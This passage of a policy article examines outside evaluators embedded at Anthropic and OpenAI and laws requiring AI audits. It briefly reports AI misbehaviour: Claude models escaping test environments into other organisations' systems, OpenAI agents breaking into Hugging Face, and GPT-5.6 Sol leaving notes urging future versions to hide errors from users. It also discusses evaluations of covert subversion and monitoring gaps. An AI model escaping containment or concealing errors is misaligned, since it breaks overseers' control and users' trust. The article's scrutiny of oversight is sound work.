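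A person reading one of those messages or files every minute for eight hours a day would need 146 working days to read them all. The investigators used other AI agents to search for harmful actions and, as Chen and colleagues note, acknowledged the limitations and biases of this method. An automated search can easily miss a kind of misconduct that nobody thought to include in its instructions.

METR called the inquiry a "brief" investigation in its title. In July it had published a fuller plan for such cases, which called for investigators to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. By October METR was also investigating incidents in which Claude models had got out of Anthropic's test environments and into other organisations' systems.

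Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring from inside the company and found weaknesses, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in production, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not disclose the redactions, which was a step back from some earlier evaluations, but they expected more transparency in future.

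### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to bringing in independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI that day. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the promised access covered how the companies train, evaluate and deploy their models.

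"Employee-like" is a vague promise because employees don't all see the same things. A safety researcher may read training records that a salesperson never sees, and both may lack access to the company's legal advice. The term's meaning therefore depended on private negotiations. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* added that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them.

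### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff had started work at the company. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These arrangements could bring an audit close to AAL-2, the second-lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels.

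Evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, though it aims to share details after an internal review when they really matter. Such details will sometimes matter. For example, METR's checklist in 2025 included whether the model did unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next, since a model that can think a lot without writing anything down is harder to monitor. The answer depends partly on the architecture, so METR has to rely on what Anthropic tells it unless Anthropic makes an exception.

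Reuters describes three tiers of access for evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. Evaluators in the top tier, which includes METR, have similar publication rights and employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

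A new evaluator may reasonably have to earn deeper access. But if Anthropic can block reports by evaluators in the lowest tier, the public can't know whether the reports it sees are typical. Anthropic could keep these evaluators' access narrow and still let them publish their main conclusion.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It described them as a first phase. Apollo's is the most detailed. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims:

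- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developer.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites an OpenAI finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

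The claim about internal use will be hard to confirm. Suppose Apollo checks 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal work, recognises every case of subversion among them, and finds none. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If OpenAI's agents had produced a million such records, as many as 1,000 could involve subversion. Apollo can disprove the claim with a single clear case, but to support it strongly, Apollo will need either a very large search or good grounds for knowing where to look.

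METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's terms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another assessment of monitoring.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR |
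|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Level of risk, incidents and the company's practices | Four claims about subversion | Misbehaviour in one training run, with a test of monitoring to follow |
| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Not reported |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, code, data and records, and employees OpenAI approves | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from the run |
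| Choice of questions | No fixed list reported | Agreed claims | METR chooses within the run |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | After OpenAI removes confidential material |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may publicly say went too far | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain the effect | Confidential information |
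| Payment | None, under METR's policy | Not reported | None, under METR's policy |

Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training to help find and fix faults. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of them.

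Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms it is supplementation. It may well make the models safer, but it does not count as an independent check on OpenAI. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The possibility of a future sale would give Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

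### What an evaluator can do with what employees say

Apollo's terms set different rules for documents and conversations. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons, but it has agreed not to do so just because the material is unfavourable. To publish something it learned from an employee, however, Apollo must either establish it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

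Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues dropped a test from a training run after the model did badly on it. Apollo would look for the old results and could publish if it found them. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn only that it had declined to confirm something. The rule has a fair purpose, since employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, but it works well only if evaluators have enough access to check what they hear.

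Critics say the evaluators have too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, which would be an obvious place to look for a dropped test. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

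OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects the relationships to deepen. These are reasonable answers for a pilot, but they don't help an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company finding out.

The pilot also falls well short of what Altman promised. An evaluator confined to agreed claims, models and periods, with a list of approved colleagues, doesn't have access like an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy OpenAI's looser commitment under the White House Accord. He points out that OpenAI cited the Accord in its announcement but did not mention Altman's pledge. Apollo itself called the pilot a first step towards broader rights.

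### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also fired three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's pledge now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

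NPR did not report why OpenAI dismissed them, and Korbak's work with the evaluators does not by itself show that he was dismissed for it. The timing could still make other employees more cautious. An employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a problem may know only that a colleague who dealt with evaluators lost his job. Companies could reduce this fear by promising in the agreement not to punish staff for speaking to evaluators, and by letting an outside body hear complaints.

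### What evaluators have asked for

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced the next day, meets much of this. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo meets part of it, since Apollo can list the questions it couldn't assess and explain how redactions affected its conclusions. But OpenAI controls which employees Apollo meets, which is hard to reconcile with the private interviews METR proposed.

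Apollo Research calls for evaluators to have access and adequate resources, and for their findings to influence development decisions. That influence is the hardest of the three to secure. METR can publish a finding that a model is dangerous without asking Anthropic's permission, but Anthropic doesn't have to change its plans in response. A developer could go further by committing in advance to delay a release, or at least to publish a reply, when an evaluator finds a serious problem.

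The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Its earlier standard, AEF-1, covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR (2025). Anthropic uses a different test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for evaluation work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may well pass Anthropic's test even though it doesn't meet the Forum's condition. The Forum's condition is better because an evaluator can have a reason to please a client without depending on it.

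### Who chooses the evaluators, and how many there are

Experts quoted by Reuters worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic responds that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that METR can publish without Anthropic's consent. METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it can't remove. These measures make a chosen evaluator more trustworthy, but a company can still choose a friendlier one next time, as the factories in Gujarat could.

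Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement, saying that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures that took decades to develop. Krell would rather have the six METR staff than not, but he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some material unread. Others in the article were more enthusiastic, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

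Krell is right that six people can't watch everything, but a small team can do useful work if it chooses its questions well. METR would find it difficult to send many more because it has a staff of roughly 35. Six people are about a sixth of that, and teams of six at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would take up two-thirds. The embedded team also can't ask other METR researchers to check a difficult result, because its material is confidential even from those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

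### A finding that readers can't fully check

METR's report of 5 November on the pace of Anthropic's research shows what evaluators can produce with deeper access. METR interviewed employees and studied about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, including benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, the work began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it.

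METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Part of the evidence, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, was that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. They also reported uncertainty and disagreement within their team.

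No outsider could have produced this estimate from public products, and it matters because faster progress leaves less time to develop tests and safeguards. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

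His safety argument is serious, because publishing methods for speeding up AI development could worsen the danger METR was measuring. But withholding them also suited Anthropic's commercial interest, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers can't tell how much each motive shaped the redactions without seeing what Anthropic removed. A second body with no commercial interest, such as the British AI Security Institute, could read the full report and say publicly whether the redactions were justified and whether the evidence supports METR's estimate. The public would then no longer have to rely on METR alone, and the redacted details would stay hidden from Anthropic's rivals.

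## Laws and public commitments that call for outside audits

Anthropic and OpenAI let embedded evaluators in voluntarily and can decline to renew the agreements. A law could remove that choice, but most existing rules don't. Some require a company to hire an outside auditor. Others require only that it disclose whether outsiders tested a model, so a company can comply even if there was almost no outside testing. A third kind gives officials the power to test models themselves. The rest are voluntary promises.

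| Rule | Kind | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools | Duty to be audited | Since July 2023 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Duty to be audited | Audits from January 2028 |
| The federal FRONTIER Act | Duty to be audited | Only a bill |
| EU Code of Practice | Duty to be evaluated, for companies that sign | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, on notified bodies | Duty to be assessed, for a few high-risk systems | From December 2027 |
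| California's SB 53 | Duty to disclose | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duty to disclose | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, on the Commission's powers | Power to test | Since August 2026 |
| Seoul commitments | Promise | Since May 2024 |
| White House Accord | Promise | Since September 2026 |

### When the EU's Code requires an outsider

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model that poses a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, but it lets them do the evaluation themselves. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a stricter rule. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show it some other way. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign.

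Companies that do sign must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outsiders if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed.

The first exception saves developers from paying for a full outside evaluation of every minor update. But the Code lets them show that a new model is similar to an older one partly through quick benchmarks, which can miss dangerous abilities. The second exception could be larger, because with only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, a developer may be able to report truthfully that everyone qualified was busy. The Commission should not count a search that began a week before release.

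The Code's wording on access is ambitious but loose. The Future of Life Institute gives examples of adequate access, including the model's activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues include full access to activations only at the deepest of their three levels, so a developer that stops at the first level provides less than the Code's examples describe. But these are only examples, and the developer makes the first judgement about what is adequate.

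The European Commission has some grounds to object if that judgement is too generous to the developer. Signatories to the Code accept that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk, which a week of prompting rarely can.

### What the Commission can test for itself

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine compliance with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

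The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can demand access through the software interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The British and American institutes have none of these powers and could only warn people about Kimi K3. The Commission could have tried to keep such a model off the European market, but it could not have retrieved copies people had already downloaded.

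Article 92 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the Commission to test any models, so a developer could release ten without the AI Office evaluating one. The Commission would also have to find its experts among the same organisations that developers use. An expert who had worked for the developer under investigation, or hoped to, would be a poor choice.

### Notified bodies

For high-risk systems, the AI Act uses notified bodies, an arrangement taken from older product laws. A notified body is an organisation that a national government has approved to assess products before they go on sale. Few AI systems will need one. A company that sells a high-risk biometric system, such as some kinds of face recognition, must use a notified body if it hasn't fully applied the relevant European standards, or if none exist. For the other high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring software, the company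 assesses itself. AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product.

The Digital Omnibus postponed these rules, largely because the standards were late. If the standards for biometric systems are still missing when the rules take effect, more of those systems will need an outside assessment, and notified bodies will have fewer agreed methods for assessing them.

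### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first American law to make frontier developers hire an auditor. It passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Each large frontier developer must commission an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

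Like California and New York, Illinois requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a broader audit that covers the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls for meeting them. The Act also requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and an auditor who took the narrower view might never check whether a company had reported them all.

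The Act requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other beyond payment for the audit, and that the payment can't depend on the result. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

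The law requires the developer to grant this access, which is better than most evaluators have had. But the rules on payment don't remove the biggest conflict of interest, because the developer still chooses its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

The audit also doesn't cover whether a developer's risk thresholds are strict enough. Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Illinois likewise doesn't decide which models are too dangerous. If a developer sets its threshold for biological weapons too high and follows its framework perfectly, an honest auditor should report that it complied.

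### Disclosure in California and New York

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. A developer that hardly uses them can comply by describing the little it does. (California's AB 1405 regulates the people who conduct audits, but doesn't make any developer hire them.)

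Illinois also requires disclosure. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a large developer's report on a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The summaries must be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare developers.

A duty to disclose whether outsiders have tested a model puts little burden on developers, and it stops them from staying silent when none have. It will be less useful if they can describe two months of work by METR and an afternoon with a consultant in the same words. Regulators could fix this by asking how many days the testing took, how much access the evaluator had, and whether the evaluator was free to publish.

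Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work. Of the three states, only Illinois has made that shift for frontier models so far.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes further than Illinois. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and divides their larger developers into two tiers by revenue and spending over three years.

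| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |
| Main question | Does the company follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Reports | Published yearly, with redactions | Also sent to the Commerce Department at least every six months |

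The yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. Developers could make auditors read documents on the premises and stop them from taking notes or making copies. These precautions protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to support a finding that the company later disputes.

The second check is more important. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), like those in California's SB 813, and every very large developer would have to hire one. The IVO would also examine models the developer uses internally, so it might find the kind of problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

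The IVO would have to judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines this as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This definition sets no upper limit on the danger. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. If its developer can persuade the IVO that the model will bring $50 billion in benefits, the model seems to pass. Nobody knows how to estimate the expected loss or the benefits reliably, and the developer has an incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

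In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King prefers licensed IVOs to detailed technical standards in the law because IVOs can adapt as models and testing methods change. That is a good reason not to name particular tests in the law, but Congress could still set a limit on acceptable risk.

The bill gives IVOs an unusual reason to be strict. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This somewhat resembles paying Gujarat's auditors for accuracy, except that the mistakes may not be discovered until after a disaster. An IVO could also protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones hard to spot.

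An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days based on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable period of 90 days based on a full written finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. The administration had no rule about evidence when it restricted Mythos and Fable, so a procedure like this would be an improvement even if officials seldom used it.

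The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in these areas. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this provision targets. Developers would have a single set of rules, but Illinois's audits might never begin.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. It went to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still there in September. If it hasn't become law by early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

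### Promises made in Seoul and Washington

Sixteen AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their models, to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved. A company could keep these promises without giving outsiders access to its models. The commitments did more to encourage safety frameworks, which the companies promised to publish, than outside testing.

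Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies can satisfy the provision on external auditing by working with either an independent auditor or an independent evaluator, whose work may be much narrower than an auditor's.

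No court can enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI cited it in November when announcing its agreements with four outside groups, and Anthropic has admitted staff from METR. But both companies had promised before the ceremony to admit evaluators, so little of this is due to the Accord. The other four signatories' actions will be a better test of its effect.

### What happened in New York City

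New York City has required audits of AI hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

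impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool recommends 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to reach 0.8 or any other figure, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without violating this law.

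In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law about four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell University graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
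|---|---|---|---|
| Had openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study can't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some employers don't use such tools, and others may have sent their notices only after people applied. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider can't tell which of these employers are right. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit doesn't show whether a company complied.

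Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which looked suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

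Selective publishing can make failure rates look much lower than they are. Suppose 100 employers have their tools audited and half the tools fall below 0.8. If 20 employers publish good results and only one publishes a bad result, the published failure rate is about 5%, when the true rate is 50%.

The state comptroller later examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints, but 75% of the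 test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

### How employers could avoid the law

The law's definition of a covered tool gave employers the easiest way to avoid an audit. A tool counts only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than anything else. Two companies could use identical software, and only the one that admitted relying on it would need an audit. Outsiders cannot easily check how much a recruiter relied on a score.

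An employer also had financial reasons not to publish. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would help the plaintiff. The employer's lawyers might well advise risking the fine. It also had little reason to fear an inspection, because applicants can't complain about a tool they never learn about. The city kept no central collection of audits, so nobody could look up which companies had posted one.

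The law put the duty on employers, although they usually license the software from a vendor. Neither the employer nor its auditor normally has access to the vendor's training data or the software's internal workings.

Some employers did change their behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. The researchers think the law's greatest benefit may be that it makes companies measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. That is useful, but it is hard to know whether the law has reduced discrimination.

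### Which of these weaknesses recur

The newer American laws avoid the worst problem, because a developer can't escape them by redescribing how it uses a model. Training a frontier model takes vast amounts of computing power, which is hard to hide. In Illinois, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, and under the FRONTIER Act officials would publish a list of large developers, so the public could see if one of them hadn't published an audit. The duty also falls on the developer, which has the records an auditor needs.

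| Weakness in Local Law 144 | Illinois's SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides whether the law applies | Largely fixed | Largely fixed |
| The auditor can't get the necessary records | Largely fixed | Largely fixed |
| No minimum result | Still there | Still there for audits, with a vague test for very large developers |
| The company chooses and pays the auditor | Still there | Still there, but an IVO needs a licence |
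| Publishing a bad result may be costly | Still there | Still there, though daily fines could reach $1 million |

The EU's Code leaves developers considerable discretion, because they choose whether to sign it and can claim its two exceptions. A signatory that publishes no outside evaluation might have broken its commitment, or it might qualify for an exception because its model was comparably safe or it failed to find an evaluator. An outsider would face the same uncertainty as the students in New York. The Commission could remove that uncertainty by publishing the exceptions developers have claimed and their reasons.

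Frontier developers could start using redactions to hide bad results. They have far more legitimate secrets than an employer with a hiring tool, which gives them more excuses for removing unfavorable findings. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to justify each redaction and send officials an unredacted copy. This would help if the officials read it more carefully than New York's officials read the 32 audits.

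### Compulsory audits now or later

The best argument for compulsory audits is that the companies that most need them are the least likely to volunteer. METR's reviews since March 2026 have mostly concerned Anthropic, which invited them. Akerman notes that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks but provide no clear way to check that developers follow them. Compulsory audits would also help careful developers, since their rivals would face the same costs and delays.

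People who would rather wait can cite the shortage of auditors and agreed methods, as the California Chamber of Commerce did when it opposed AB 1405. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards that barely exist for frontier models. Hurried auditors in a new market could produce reassuring reports that mean little, and a bad audit can be worse than none if people trust it. New York's experience supports this worry, because the published audits probably made hiring tools look fairer than they were.

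Another concern is that audit requirements could burden small companies. Rep. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, praises it for sparing startups from rules meant for the most powerful models, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. That answers the objection fairly well, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

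The shortage of methods is a good reason not to make a developer's right to sell its model depend on an auditor's verdict yet. It is a weaker reason to delay checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, reported its incidents and gave evaluators the access it claimed, since auditors can establish this from records and interviews. Waiting also won't produce many new auditors by itself, because few people will train for the work until someone is required to pay for it.

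Illinois's timetable is a reasonable compromise because it leaves about 18 months between the law's passage and the first mandatory audits. The state could use some of that time to arrange trial audits and decide who will check the auditors' work. If the first reports in 2028 find that every developer complied, Illinois should have someone else repeat a few of the audits before accepting the result.
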